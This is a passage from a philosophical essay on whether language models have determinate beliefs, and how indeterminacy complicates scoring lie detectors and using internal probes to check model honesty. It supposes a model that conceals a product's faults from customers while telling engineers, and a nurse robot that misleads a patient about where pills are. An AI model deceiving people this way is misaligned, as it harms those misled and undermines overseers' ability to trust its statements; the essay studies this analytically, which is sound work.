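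Indeterminate beliefs would make it harder to measure a lie detector's accuracy. Suppose its designers test it on 100 statements by a language model. In 80 cases it is clear whether the model was lying, and the detector classifies 72 of these correctly. In the other 20 it is indeterminate, and the detector classifies 5 as lies and 15 as honest. If all 20 count as lies under one acceptable standard for belief, the detector's score is 77 out of 100 (72 + 5). If none of them count as lies under another, its score is 87 (72 + 15). We couldn't find out which score was correct by studying those statements further. The designers could leave out the 20 indeterminate cases, but then they wouldn't know how to interpret the detector's verdict on the next one.

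To find out what a model believes, we can usually ask in several ways and see whether the answers agree. Smith and colleagues point out that this method is least reliable when a model is lying, which is when we need it most, because a model that is keeping up a lie will give the same false answer each time. So researchers infer its belief from what it says in other contexts. But if prompts can change what a model believes, it may not have the same belief in those contexts as in the one where it lies.

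### How a determinist could answer

A determinist might say that a model whose answers depend so much on the prompt definitely has no belief about the matter, and so definitely isn't lying. But this would excuse too much. A model could have accurate information about a product's faults, use it when writing to engineers, and conceal it from customers. Its answers would then vary a great deal with the audience, which would be a reason to suspect it of deception.

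A better reply is that the answer depends on what the network is doing when it produces the statement. If a probe could reliably read the model's internal marks for truth, we could check whether Gemini still marked "I am Qwen" as false while claiming to be Qwen. If it did, and the mark helped shape its answers, the claim would look like pretence or deception. If the mark had changed to "true", the claim would look like a mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that belief-like representations, if they exist, will let us check models' honesty even on subjects where we don't know the truth. This could settle many cases that now look indeterminate. But some would remain unsettled if, for instance, the network marked the claim as false in one part and true in another, and used both marks.

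An epistemicist can say there is a fact even then, though nobody could discover it. That would preserve the Determinacy View, but it wouldn't help anyone who has to label the statement or decide what to do about the model.

When a robot says something false, people can often decide what to do about it without deciding whether to call its internal states beliefs. Suppose a nurse's assistant robot tells a patient that the pills are in the top drawer when they aren't. If nobody told the robot that the pills had moved, the hospital should correct its records. If the robot had the right location stored and used it to keep the patient away from the pills, the hospital should take it out of service. If it had both locations stored, and used one when fetching pills and the other when answering patients, the engineers can find out why and repair it, whether or not there is a fact about where it believed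 the pills were.
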